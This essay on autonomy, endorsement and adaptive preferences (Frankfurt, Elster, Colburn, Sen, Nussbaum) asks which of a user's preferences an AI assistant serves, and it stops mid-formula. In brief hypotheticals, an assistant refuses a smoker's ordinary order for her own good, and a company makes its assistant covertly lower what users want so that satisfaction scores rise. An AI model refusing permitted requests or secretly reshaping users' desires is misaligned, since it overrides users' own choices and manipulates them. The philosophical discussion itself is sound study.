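# Autonomy, adaptive preferences and AI: does endorsing a preference make it one that an assistant should follow?

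## What do autonomy and endorsement mean, and why do they matter for AI?

Autonomy is self-government, which means acting on motives, values or reasons that are one's own. A person falls short of it when something else drives her, such as a threat, a manipulator, or a compulsion she would get rid of if she could. Immanuel Kant used the word for the will's power to give itself the moral law. Most philosophers who write about autonomy now mean something more modest called personal autonomy, which people can show or lack in any part of their lives.

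It is hard to say what makes a preference "one's own". Nobody chooses their upbringing, and people pick up much of what they want from parents, schools, religions and neighbours. Some people have learned to want very little because poverty or oppression left them few options, yet they will say on reflection that this is how they wish to live. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such preferences are really theirs. The question now matters in practice for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which give advice and carry out tasks, because somebody has to decide which of a user's preferences they should serve.

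The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions require that a person can reason, can control herself and does not systematically deceive herself. Authenticity conditions require that the desires she acts on are in some sense her own. The entry also distinguishes autonomy, which concerns a person's stance towards her desires, from freedom, which is the ability to act on them without constraint. A person can lack autonomy in one part of her life and have it in the rest, as with an addicted smoker who runs her affairs well but cannot stop smoking.

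### Approving of one's own desires

The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave the most influential account of what makes a desire a person's own. They began from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Lecture notes from Pomona College on Frankfurt's 1971 article give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wishes that she did not want one. Her craving is a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, and her wish is a second-order desire, which is a desire about which first-order desires to have.

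Frankfurt defines a second-order volition as the desire that a particular first-order desire should be the one that moves a person to act. Some second-order desires are not volitions. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, without wanting to take the drug. When the smoker lights up in spite of herself, she is moved by a desire that she does not want to move her. Frankfurt concludes that she acts against her own will, though nobody has forced her to smoke. If she is instead delighted to be a smoker and wants the craving to move her to smoke, then she smokes of her own free will, even if she is so addicted that she would have smoked anyway.

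Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a desire or value she has. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* uses this idea to define autonomy as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, revise them where there is reason to, and act on the ones one keeps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports that Dworkin's definition is also based on the ability to ask whether one identifies with a desire or would rather override it, and that he describes higher-order preferences as the agent's "true self".

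Frankfurt asks for less than approval. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005), a person makes a motive her own by consenting to it, whether gladly or "in weary resignation". How she came by the motive does not matter, because what counts is her present effort to manage herself. Nor does it matter what the motive is for. The unity of will he describes is "purely structural", meaning that the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. These points look more troubling when a person has given up fighting her situation than when the example is a cigarette, because on Frankfurt's standard her resignation can be enough to make the motive hers. She might still fail a stricter test that required endorsement in the sense of approval.

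### The Deferential Wife and four kinds of theory

Theories of autonomy differ over whether the right kind of reflection is enough for autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* sets out the classification that most of the literature uses.

On a procedural account, such as Frankfurt's or Dworkin's, a preference is autonomous if it passed, or would pass, the right kind of reflection. These accounts are content-neutral, which means they don't rule out any preference because of what it is for. For example, someone who reflects well could autonomously choose to join a convent, live in a commune or work at a bank.

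A weak substantive account of autonomy adds a value-laden condition, usually about the person's attitude to herself, such as having self-respect or a sense of her own worth. It still doesn't directly restrict what an autonomous person may want.

On a strong substantive account, some preferences cannot be autonomous because of their content. The standard examples are preferences for enslavement or subservience.

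In Marina Oshana's social-relational account, autonomy requires actual power over the choices that set the direction of one's life, so it depends on outside conditions as well as on the mind. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, groups Oshana with the strong substantive theorists, but notes that the philosopher Natalie Stoljar treats her separately. There is good reason to follow Stoljar, because a slave who hates his slavery has no control over his life even though no theorist would object to what he wants.

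The case on which these theories most often disagree comes from Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect* (1991, first published in 1973). Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his career and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. He does not give way to her on other matters in return. She tends not to form interests and ideals of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy, and proud to serve him.

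Hill asked whether servility can be a vice, given that a person who sacrifices only her own interests seems to leave nobody else with a right to complain. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) recalls his answer that one way to lack self-respect is to fail to appreciate one's equal basic rights, either by not knowing that one has them or by valuing them too little. Autonomy theorists use his example for a different purpose, and they usually simplify it first. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Michael Garnett stipulates that the wife faces no violence or ruinous divorce, and that deference is not merely the best of her bad options. He admits that this is unrealistic, since many women who accept unequal relationships do so because their alternatives are worse. The stipulation isolates the hard case of a woman who regards deference as an ideal and would choose it even without those pressures.

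A procedural theorist can call this woman autonomous if she has reflected on her deference and endorses it. A weak substantive theorist will doubt that someone who counts her own interests as minor has the self-worth that autonomy requires. A strong substantive theorist will deny that she is autonomous because she prefers subservience, however carefully she arrived at that preference. For Oshana, autonomy depends on who actually controls a person's life, so this woman is less than fully autonomous because she has given up that control, even if her ability to choose is intact.

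Garnett explains why the disagreement is so hard to resolve. If self-government means government by the self, a theorist must say what the self is. Modern theorists identify it by the role that attitudes play in a person's psychology, such as which ones she identifies with and which ones she would defend. Human psychology is so pliable that almost any attitude can play that role, including deference. The wife's deference may therefore belong to her deepest self, in which case she governs herself when she defers. A theorist who rejects this conclusion can say that her values are false or that they subordinate her, but he must then explain why a false value amounts to a failure of self-government rather than some other misfortune. The procedural theorist has to accept that the wife is autonomous, which many people find incredible, and the substantive theorist risks describing something other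 than self-government.

### Is it hers, is it good for her, may anyone interfere?

These arguments are heated partly because people conflate three questions: whether a preference is the person's own, whether satisfying it is good for her, and whether anyone may act against it.

These questions can have different answers for the same preference. The delighted smoker has a preference of her own that is bad for her, and most people would still think it wrong to snatch the packet from her hand. A man whom a hypnotist has secretly made fond of running has a preference that is good for him but arguably not his own. Philosophers distinguish the first two questions by contrasting self-rule with right-rule, since a person may govern herself badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists think any account of autonomy should keep the two distinct. This is easy for procedural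 accounts and harder for strong substantive ones.

The third question is the one most often confused with the first. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for her own good without her consent, and philosophers commonly hold that autonomy protects people against it. That gives them a motive to set a low standard for autonomy. The philosopher Uma Narayan, for example, counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion, and one of her concerns is to limit what the state may do to people. Her standard may be a sensible rule for officials, but it does very little to settle whether the Deferential Wife's preferences are her own in any deeper sense. Walsh reports the worry from the opposite direction: if a choice merely expresses oppressive socialisation, why not intervene? But even if a preference is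 not the wife's own, it doesn't follow that others may override it. The person who intervenes might know less than she does, make her life worse, or have no standing to meddle. Someone can doubt the wife's autonomy and still think that nobody should stop her from moving to the new city.

### Endorsement as something for an AI to serve

An alignment target is what an AI system is built to serve. Possible targets for an assistant include the user's instructions, preferences, interests and values, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel has compared in detail. The choice often makes no difference. For example, a person who asks for a train timetable wants one, would approve of wanting one, and is better off with it.

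What an assistant is built to serve does make a difference in the smoker's case. Suppose she has asked her assistant to help her give up cigarettes, and one evening she tells it to order a carton. An assistant built to follow instructions would order it. An assistant built to serve her interests, as its makers understand them, might refuse, and might also refuse the delighted smoker, who never asked for help. An assistant built to serve what she endorses would go by her resolution to quit, and might remind her of it and ask whether she has changed her mind. It would place the order for the delighted smoker.

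The third design is appealing because reflection gives a person the chance to disown an impulse. On many accounts, reflection also involves checking a desire against reliable beliefs, so desires that rest on a mistake tend to drop out. The standard still comes from the person herself, so the company that makes the assistant does not have to decide whether smoking is compatible with a good life. Frankfurt and Dworkin had a similar thought about human interference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their idea was that decisions rooted in a person's values deserve protection, while we may not need to honour a weak-willed decision that she makes against her own better judgement.

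How far this leaves the user in charge depends on whether endorsement means approval she has actually given or approval she would give after reflecting. The assistant can ask her what she actually approves of, but somebody has to estimate what she would approve of after reflecting, and an assistant that acts on its own estimate has taken over part of her role in governing herself.

The Deferential Wife raises a different difficulty. Suppose she asks an assistant to write a letter turning down a job because her husband would rather have her at home. Her request matches her preference, which she will endorse with some pride if she reflects on it. She has no impulse that reflection would remove, and she need not have any of her facts wrong. An assistant that defers, meaning that it acts on a user's preference without testing or contesting it, will write the letter, and so will one that first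 checks whether she endorses her preference. Neither would take into account how she came to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) connects her with what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which are shaped by what is, or seems, available: where women cannot get an education or a good job and so depend on men for money, a woman is more likely to want to serve her husband.

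## How does sour grapes differ from deliberately changing what one wants?

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title refers to a fable by La Fontaine, which Elster quotes at the start of the chapter of the same name. A starving fox sees ripe red grapes high on a trellis and wants to eat them. He cannot reach them, so he declares that they are too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining.

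Elster thinks something has gone wrong, even if the fox feels better. The fox felt a tension between what he wanted and what he could do. Psychologists call this tension cognitive dissonance, and have tried to observe people reducing it in experiments. Getting the grapes would have ended it, but the fox stopped wanting them instead, without deciding to. Elster attributes the change to a drive that works "behind his back". If someone asks the fox why he doesn't want the grapes, he will mention their taste, but he stopped wanting them because they were out of reach. He did want them once, which sets him apart from people whom lifelong poverty has kept from ever wanting more.

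Elster is criticizing utilitarianism, or at least the kind that judges a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. Suppose an official has to decide whether to give the fox the grapes. If the official refuses, the fox soon stops wanting them and is left with no unsatisfied want. Elster observes that this kind of utilitarian would therefore count no loss of welfare. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was convinced he would never get them, so it is hard to see how the official could use that preference to justify excluding him.

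In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton separates two complaints about the theory. The first is that if people's wants adapted to anything at all, every policy would satisfy them, and the theory would give the official no reason to choose one over another. The second is that the theory gets the fox's case wrong, because he would have been better off with the grapes, however good he is at making the best of things.

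Elster objects to only some ways of fitting one's wants to one's possibilities. He calls doing so deliberately "character planning". Holton's examples are the Stoic and the Buddhist, who want desires that fit the world and work on themselves to acquire them. The Stoics wanted freedom as well as happiness. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, quotes Epictetus's warning that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. Elster also accepts that a person can find a kind of freedom in embracing the inevitable.

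He also says that a planner can aim for wants that match her possibilities exactly, whereas the fox tends to overshoot and dislike what he can't have more than he needs to. The planner usually learns to think more of what she has, while the fox thinks less of what he can't have. But Elster warns against expecting too much of planning. He points out that trying to fall asleep keeps most insomniacs awake, and he sees "hubris" in the idea that one can be the master of one's soul.

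### Elster's three ways of drawing the line

Those differences are only tendencies, since a clumsy planner might overshoot too. Elster needs a sharper distinction to show that sour grapes undermines autonomy and character planning doesn't. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three candidates in Elster's work and rejects them all.

In one passage Elster calls the fox's change a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with character planning, which people carry out by conscious strategies. Colburn replies that the Stoic's training also has causes and effects. Causation can't distinguish the two unless character planning escapes physical causation, which Elster never argues.

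The phrase "behind his back" suggests that sour grapes undermines autonomy because the change in preference is unconscious, which is closer to the right explanation but far too broad. People don't normally make themselves hungry, or make themselves want sleep at the end of the day, by conscious effort. If an unconscious origin were enough to make a preference non-autonomous, almost nobody would eat or sleep autonomously.

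Colburn spends longest on Elster's remark that drives shape the fox's preferences, whereas meta-preferences shape the planner's. A meta-preference is much the same as Frankfurt's second-order desire, so the remark fits Frankfurt's theory and Dworkin's. As a counterexample, Colburn imagines a woman who is always very hungry and cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can get as much of it as possible. Her ordinary desire for food shapes her new taste, yet she is plainly planning her character.

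The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a case in which the meta-preference criterion errs in the other direction. A wife raised to value obedience doesn't want to wash the dishes. Her higher-order wish to have only obedient desires leads her to suppress this reluctance without noticing. The criterion classifies her as a character planner. But Colburn points out that her wish to be obedient might itself be sour grapes, if she formed it because a chauvinistic society had little to offer an independent woman. The criterion rules out this possibility by definition, but whether it is true ought to be a question for psychologists.

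Colburn traces the trouble to Elster's lack of a positive account of autonomy. Elster treats autonomy as a "mere residual", meaning whatever is left after setting aside the desires that bad mechanisms produced. This can't explain what makes a mechanism bad.

### Would the explanation survive if the person knew it?

Colburn defines a person as autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. Deciding for herself requires endorsement and independence.

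A person meets the endorsement condition if she would judge her aims valuable were she to reflect on them, even if she never has. Colburn gives the example of a gifted geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever consciously weighing it against music, but who could have explained the choice if anyone had asked. A person meets the independence condition if her reflection is free of influences that would make the decision less than fully her own. Since nobody is free of all influence, Colburn means to exclude only things like hypnosis and brainwashing, and he looks for what they have in common.

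Colburn's answer is covert influence. An influence is covert if it has to stay hidden from the person in order to explain her preference. The test is whether the true explanation of her preference could still be the explanation if she knew it. If it couldn't, she doesn't hold the preference independently. He offers freedom from covert influence only as a necessary condition for independence, and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

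Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. A woman in the audience comes to want ice cream and thinks she wants it because it is delicious. If she finds out about the adverts, she may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving, or she may decide that she has good reasons for wanting ice cream. Either way, the adverts no longer fully explain a desire she sincerely holds. By contrast, she can learn that she wants supper because her stomach is empty and go on wanting it for that reason. This distinction lets Colburn avoid condemning every preference that has an unconscious origin.

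The fox fails the test because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. The woman who trained herself to like cheap food passes because she knows why she likes it and still does. Colburn allows that something may still be wrong with her situation. He also requires someone who deliberately changes what she wants to meet the endorsement condition, so she must be disposed to approve of the kind of person she is trying to become.

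Colburn's test is a clear improvement on Elster's three attempts, but it covers fewer cases than he claims. He holds that adaptive preference formation is always covert. But the fox's case depends on a false belief about the grapes, and Holton notes that the fox could have simply stopped wanting them without making any mistake. Similarly, a man's longing for a former lover might fade because it was making him miserable, though he never resolved to get over her. He can learn that this is what happened and be content with it. Breakey counts such changes as sensible adaptation, even when they are largely unconscious. Colburn's test is good at detecting self-deception about why one wants something, but people can adapt to their circumstances without deceiving themselves.

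### Coherence, resignation and reflection

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, looks instead at the preferences a person ends up with. He argues that they are coherent after character planning (deliberately changing what one wants) but not after sour grapes. The fox in the fable turns against the grapes he can't reach without reconsidering what makes grapes worth eating, so his new preference conflicts with his own standards, whereas a character planner can revise the standards too.

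*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) gives the example of a driver choosing a car. He has a long commute, so he cares more about fuel economy than about an elegant interior. He then finds that he can't get the economical car. If he now decides that elegance matters more, he has made an error, because his commute is as long as before.

David Zimmerman objects that Bovens wrongly focuses on the content of preferences and so overlooks important varieties of sour grapes, and Colburn agrees. A fox who persuaded himself that all red grapes are sour would have perfectly consistent preferences but would be more deluded than the original fox.

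People sometimes set out to extinguish their desires because oppression has left them no prospect of satisfying them. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, calls this self-abnegating resignation, and holds that it can compromise a person's autonomy even though she does it on purpose. He concedes that it remains unclear how this differs from planning guided by her own values. Colburn's test does little to clarify the difference, because a servant who stamps out her wish for an education knows why she is doing it and might approve of the result. Against Zimmerman, one could say that she is autonomous but badly treated, and that the remedy is to treat her better.

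The philosopher Donald Bruckner is less concerned with where preferences come from. As Breakey describes his view, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired it autonomously, so long as she could autonomously retain it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. Now an adult and free of them, she loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, whatever one thinks of her parents.

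Bruckner and Colburn would judge the cinema example differently. If the woman would endorse her wish for ice cream on reflection, it passes Bruckner's test even before anyone tells her about the adverts. For Colburn, the wish lacks independence as long as the adverts explain why she has it. Bruckner's approach seems right for Amy, who can't choose a different childhood but can decide what to keep from the one she had. It is less reassuring for the wife in Friedman's example, who would presumably endorse her obedience.

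A lot also depends on what the person knows when she reflects. Breakey cites Epictetus's remark that men flatter girls from the age of fourteen, until the girls put their hopes in adorning themselves. Girls who adapt in this way may not know what other sources of happiness are open to them, or how soon the happiness they get from adornment will fade. Breakey expects only accurate and informed adaptation to survive reflection.

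### "Help me stop wanting this"

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that a conservatoire has just rejected her for the third time, and asks it to help her stop wanting to be a composer. She is planning her character, and she knows why. Colburn discusses a similar case in a footnote, where someone who has failed to change his own preferences might ask an expert to change them covertly. Colburn thinks that what matters is the decision to use the expert's techniques, which would not be covert even though the techniques would be.

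By the same reasoning, the assistant may help the user, perhaps with methods that work better when she isn't watching for them. If it did the same to someone who hadn't asked, it would be in the same position as the cinema. Elster's argument against the utilitarian suggests why this could happen. If a company judged its assistant only by whether users got what they wanted, it could improve the results by getting users to want less.

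The assistant also has to choose how to help. It could easily disparage music by telling the user that composers are miserable and that nobody listens to new work. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a similar case, a teenager who lacks the talent to compose great music and turns to philosophy, and his analysis shows what would be wrong with this method. The teenager has a reason to give up her first preference because it is painful to have, but that pain is no evidence that a composer's life would be less good. Similarly, if someone offered you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it was true. An assistant that exaggerated the drawbacks of music would be leading the user to do what the fox does when it calls the grapes sour. It could instead help her to see more value in the things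 she is able to do.

She may not need to stop wanting it. Enoch points out that someone who ranks composing first, philosophy second and law third can take up philosophy when composing is no longer possible, without changing her mind about anything. Her preference is adaptive in his sense only if she comes to believe that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. The assistant could ask the user whether she wants help choosing something else or relief from the longing. Enoch accepts that relief is often worth having, and that people who keep aiming at what they can't get are irrational in their own way.

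The assistant should also find out whether she is right that composing is out of reach. Elster quotes the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer, which asks for serenity about what we can't change, courage to change what we can, and the wisdom to tell them apart. The user may not know about other schools, or about composers who never attended one. Or her husband might not let her take lessons. Her request could then be the kind of resignation that worries Zimmerman, though she might phrase it in the same words. The assistant can't tell unless it asks what is stopping her. If she replies that she has thought about all this and wants some peace, neither Colburn's test nor Bruckner's gives the assistant a reason to refuse.

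## Why did Sen and Nussbaum distrust preferences formed in deprivation?

The Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry mainly about someone who has gone without schooling, medical care or money of her own since childhood. Unlike Elster's fox, she may never have wanted what she lacks. Elster asks how a preference came about, and Ingrid Robeyns points out in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that his definition makes no reference to how well the person is living. Sen and Nussbaum look first at her food, health and safety, and become suspicious when she is more content than they would expect from those conditions.

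A preference can therefore trouble Sen and Nussbaum even if it passes Colburn's test for covert influence. For example, a woman may know that she expects little because nobody has ever offered her more, and still expect little.

### Satisfaction as a measure of how people are doing

A government that wants to know how well its citizens are doing could ask how happy they are, or how far their desires are met. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, argues that both measures fail for people who have been deprived for a long time. They may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or resigned to their fate, and they may think the existing order legitimate. It then makes good sense for them to enjoy "small mercies" and to want only what seems feasible, because this protects them from disappointment. But as a result, they may report more happiness and fewer unmet desires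 than much richer people who expect more. A government that relied on these measures would conclude that they needed little help.

On Sen's view, a hungry labourer isn't irrational to take pleasure in a decent meal, but an official would be wrong to infer from that pleasure that the labourer has enough to eat.

Sen proposes judging people's well-being by their capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something. His examples include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, and appearing in public without shame. He counts the capability to be happy as one of them, but not as a substitute for the rest. Researchers can observe many of these things without asking people how satisfied they are. For example, Sen reports 102 women for every 100 men in Africa, but only 93 in India. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women at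 Africa's ratio. A survey of Indians' satisfaction with their lives could not have revealed this.

Some anthropologists had objected that the idea of a woman's personal welfare makes little sense in parts of rural India. They reported that a typical village woman, if asked about her own welfare, will find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family is doing. Sen replies that such perceptions vary within a society and change when women take paid work or become politically active. He adds that hunger and illness are bad for a person whether or not she has any view about her welfare. And where families give women less food and medical care than men, a woman's habit of thinking only of the family helps this inequality last.

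He explains the last point with a model of the household as a place of both cooperation and conflict. A husband and wife each do better together than apart, but they can divide what they produce in many ways, and a division that is better for one is worse for the other. Sen suggests that, other things being equal, a person will get a worse deal if she puts less value on her own well-being or if the family regards her contribution as small. Low expectations can therefore help cause deprivation as well as hide it. Sen cites Maria Mies's study of women who made lace at home in Narsapur, India. Dealers sold the lace on the world market, but the women accepted the common view that making it was a spare-time activity rather than real work, so they could not bargain for a fair wage.

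### Widows and widowers after the Bengal famine

Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out around Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Lal and Seal published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949), and Sen discusses them in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with about one in forty of the widows. Almost all of these widowers answered "indifferent", which none of the widows did.

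Almost all of the gap between the sexes was in reports of indifferent health. Illness is a fairly definite condition, but people judge whether their health is indifferent by how healthy they expect to be. Sen had other evidence that Indian women received less food and medical attention than men, so he did not believe the widows were really so much healthier. He took their answers to show that they had learned to regard poor health as normal.

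The figures alone can't establish this. They record what people said about their health, without medical examinations to check it against, and they come from one area in an exceptional year. The widows may have been younger on average, since wives were usually younger than their husbands, or they may have thought it improper to complain to an official. Sen noticed a similar kind of problem in another survey, which asked people receiving cooked food during the same famine which of their relatives had died, and found an excess of male deaths. He noted that more women than men received this food, and that a woman typically has more male than female relatives in her immediate family, including her husband. The survey was therefore likely to exaggerate the deaths of men.

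Sen (2002) makes a similar argument about whole Indian states in *Health*. People in Kerala live longer than people elsewhere in India but report far more illness, while people in Bihar live shorter lives and report very little. This supports his claim that self-reported illness can be "extremely misleading". But people who have good schools and see doctors regularly are more likely to know they have high blood pressure, so the difference could be due to knowledge rather than contentment.

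*Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) found only one published study, by Subramanian and colleagues in 2009, that had tested Sen's view on Indian household data. In that study, Indians with no education reported more illness than the best educated, the opposite of what his view would lead us to expect. Deprived people evidently notice and report much of what is wrong with them. Sen is right that a lack of complaints doesn't prove good health, but he has not shown that the poor generally complain too little.

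### Vasanti and Jayamma

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some preferences are bad guides to social policy. Two of her main examples are women she met in India.

Vasanti's husband abused her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of women's lot in life, something that came with depending on men and with having left her own family to live in her husband's home. Nussbaum says that Vasanti did not yet think of the abuse as unjust, illegal or a violation of her rights.

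Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The men there did lighter work for more pay, and only they could be promoted. Jayamma didn't protest. As Nussbaum describes her, she knew this was how things were and didn't waste energy getting upset.

Vasanti suffered from her treatment and put up with it, whereas Jayamma seems hardly to have minded hers. Nussbaum begins the book version of her essay with a passage about a condition like Jayamma's. The narrator recalls a doctor who was upset by the dirty quarters where the women of a household lived. She says he was right to be upset but wrong to think the dirt caused the women constant pain, because people who think little of themselves don't see neglect as unjust and so aren't hurt by it.

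Nussbaum concludes that a willingness to put up with abuse should not have the same role in policy as a wish to be safe from it. She also thinks something is wrong when a woman doesn't see herself as a citizen with rights and equal worth, even if this doesn't distress her.

### Why better information is not enough

Defenders of preferences can reply that policy should satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and thought clearly, rather than the ones they have now. The economist John Harsanyi held a view like this, which set aside preferences that rest on factual errors, careless thinking or strong emotion. This approach would help in some cases. If Vasanti had known that the law was on her side and that she could get a loan, she might have wanted to leave much sooner.

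Nussbaum doubts that this kind of correction goes far enough. Jayamma could see what the men at the kiln did and had a fair idea of what they earned, but it had not occurred to her that she was entitled to the same. She could not have learned this by looking around more carefully, because it is a claim about what people are owed. She could be well informed and reason without error, and still regard the men's higher wages as the natural order.

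A theorist could go further and count only the preferences that people form when they are free from intimidation and regard themselves as equals. Nussbaum would welcome these conditions, but she points out that anyone who imposes them has already decided that people ought to live this way. Harsanyi made a similar decision when he excluded malicious preferences such as sadism. A sadist can have his facts right, so the reason for ignoring what he wants has to be a moral view about how people should treat each other.

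The same problem arises when we try to say which adaptations are harmless. Breakey mentions Nussbaum's example of a child who wishes she could fly and later gives up the wish. Her preference has adapted to what is possible, and she is better off for it. Jayamma had also adjusted to what was possible at the kiln. To explain why only Jayamma's case calls for a change in policy, we need to say that women are owed equal pay and that nobody is owed the ability to fly. Nussbaum's account of what people are owed is a list of central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone.

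This is a good argument against the idea that preferences can be corrected using only facts and logic. It doesn't show that Nussbaum's list is the right one, or that deprivation distorts most of what poor people want. Nussbaum counts it as support for her list if people who have enjoyed a capability want to keep it. David Clark asked people in poor South African communities what a good life involves, and found that most would probably endorse most of the capabilities that she and Sen recommend. His finding gives the list some support, but if people who lack these things want them anyway, adapted preferences may be a smaller problem than the two women's stories suggest.

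### Did they really prefer what they had?

The philosopher Harriet Baber argues that such stories don't undermine the theory that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. In her view, a preference is a ranking of options rather than a feeling. Jayamma accepted low pay because the alternative was no pay, which doesn't show that she preferred it to a man's wage. If she would have taken a man's wage if offered one, then she was not getting what she preferred, and was already badly off according to the theory.

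Baber is right that acceptance is not preference. But her defence gives up much of what made preferences attractive as a measure, because surveys and markets show only how people respond to the options they have. Somebody would have to work out what Jayamma would choose if she had other options. Sen's essay also suggests a harder case, in which a woman turns down higher pay because she thinks it properly belongs to men. She would then count as well off even by her full ranking of the options, but Sen would still regard her as deprived if she was overworked and underfed.

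Breakey makes a related criticism of Nussbaum's use of Vasanti. Vasanti hated the abuse, so she had not adapted her preferences to it. He calls her condition resignation and says people can fall into it when they learn from experience that nothing they do makes things better, or when other people teach them that their wishes don't count. Breakey thinks reformers should challenge such beliefs with evidence and argument, which they can do while accepting that many of a woman's other preferences are her own.

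Vasanti's later actions fit his description. In Nussbaum's (2012) account, she earned a small income making eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops, and her brothers lent her the money for another machine. She disliked depending on them, since they had families of their own and could have stopped helping at any time. The Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), an Indian organisation, helped her get a loan, which she used to repay her brothers. She doesn't sound like someone who had lost the wish for a better life.

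Nussbaum had partly anticipated the criticism, since she wondered in her essay whether "preference" was the right word for Vasanti's attitude. Sen lists resignation among the things that make satisfaction a poor measure, but his case against the two measures is stronger for people like Jayamma, who have stopped minding, than for people who are resigned. If a resigned woman is miserable, a question about happiness might well reveal it, and if she still wants to be safe, she has an unmet desire.

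### The charge of condescension

Another worry is that talk of adaptive preferences can lead well-off outsiders to look down on poor women and treat their decisions as mere symptoms of deprivation. Robeyns takes this worry seriously. She warns scholars against finding adaptive preferences where there are none, and quotes Clark's later judgement that the evidence gives the idea "only limited support".

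Sen answers that development experts should see a woman as an agent, not a "patient". He expects women to change their circumstances and their view of themselves largely through their own work and politics. He cites Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most of them had more money to spend because of their work, and more say in how to spend it. They also clearly understood how much their families depended on them.

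People also adapt to deprivation in rich countries. Robeyns describes research by Tania Burchardt on a large group of British people born in 1970. Among those who could have stayed in full-time education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. We can suspect that some of these teenagers had learned from their backgrounds to expect too little, without thinking them foolish.

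Nussbaum replies that she wants governments to give people opportunities, which they may decline. Breakey reports that she also accepts the common view that an adaptive preference can be a good reason for someone to give or refuse consent in her own life, but not for deciding what other people should have. If the kiln offered to train Jayamma as a brick-moulder, she could decline, but her lack of interest would not justify the owner's refusing to train other women.

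## How can an adapted preference be told from a choice among bad options?

Jayamma might turn down training as a brick-moulder because she doesn't want the job, or because she wants it but expects the men to make her life miserable if she takes it. The kiln owner would see the same refusal either way, and might conclude that she didn't want the job.

The Pirzadi women of India, who belong to a Sufi Muslim community, present a similar puzzle. They live in purdah, or relative seclusion at home, and veil in public. *Minds of Their Own* (Narayan, 2002) reports that the women are aware of the drawbacks, though an outsider might suppose they have simply learned to want this. Many complain that the burqa makes them giddy in hot weather, and that they can't see properly in it and trip into drains. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They also know that purdah has deprived them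 of schooling and kept them ignorant of much that happens around them, and they call themselves "frogs in a well".

The same women see advantages in veiling. For many, the burqa is part of who they are, and they would feel more uncomfortable without it than in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard it as a sign of modesty and of their higher standing among Muslim women. Others like being able to hurry out with it over their old housework clothes. A woman can also tell her husband she is going to the bazaar, go to the cinema with a friend instead, and walk past him in the street unrecognised.

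Narayan uses this evidence against two stereotypes. The "prisoner of patriarchy" veils only because others force her to, and the "dupe of patriarchy" veils because she fully agrees with the practice. Narayan thinks most real women are neither. They choose a bundle of things they want and things they don't, and they lack the power to choose only the parts they want. She calls this "bargaining with patriarchy", which is the title of an article by Kandiyoti (1988), who wanted scholars to compare women's actual strategies instead of treating patriarchy as one abstract thing.

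The complaints are good evidence that these women are bargaining, since someone who had fully adapted to the burqa would presumably have stopped minding the heat. They are weaker evidence about the parts of the bundle that the women praise. A woman who bargains over the burqa might still have adapted to her lack of schooling, or might value her standing among Muslim women more than she would if she had other ways to gain respect. Narayan herself suggests that people may see blatant oppression more clearly than the subtle kind, which can seem not to be oppression at all. We know about the bargaining only because the women talked about their reasons, which an observer could not have learned just by seeing them veiled.

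### Three women who choose alike

Choices can reveal little about the reasons behind them, as an invented example shows. Three women, A, B and C, have up to three options, which are paid work, work at home and idleness. A values these at 10, 6 and 2 points. B agrees with A about the last two but has come to value paid work at only 3, perhaps because no woman she knew ever had a paid job. C has the same values as A, but she expects her family to punish her if she takes a job, which would lower the overall value of paid work to her by 7 points, from 10 to 3.

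People sometimes fail to choose what is best by their own lights. Economists and AI researchers often model this with a logistic choice rule, under which such mistakes become rarer as the gap in value grows. The chance of choosing an option x is

P(x) = e^v(x) ÷ (the sum of e^v(y) over every option y on offer)

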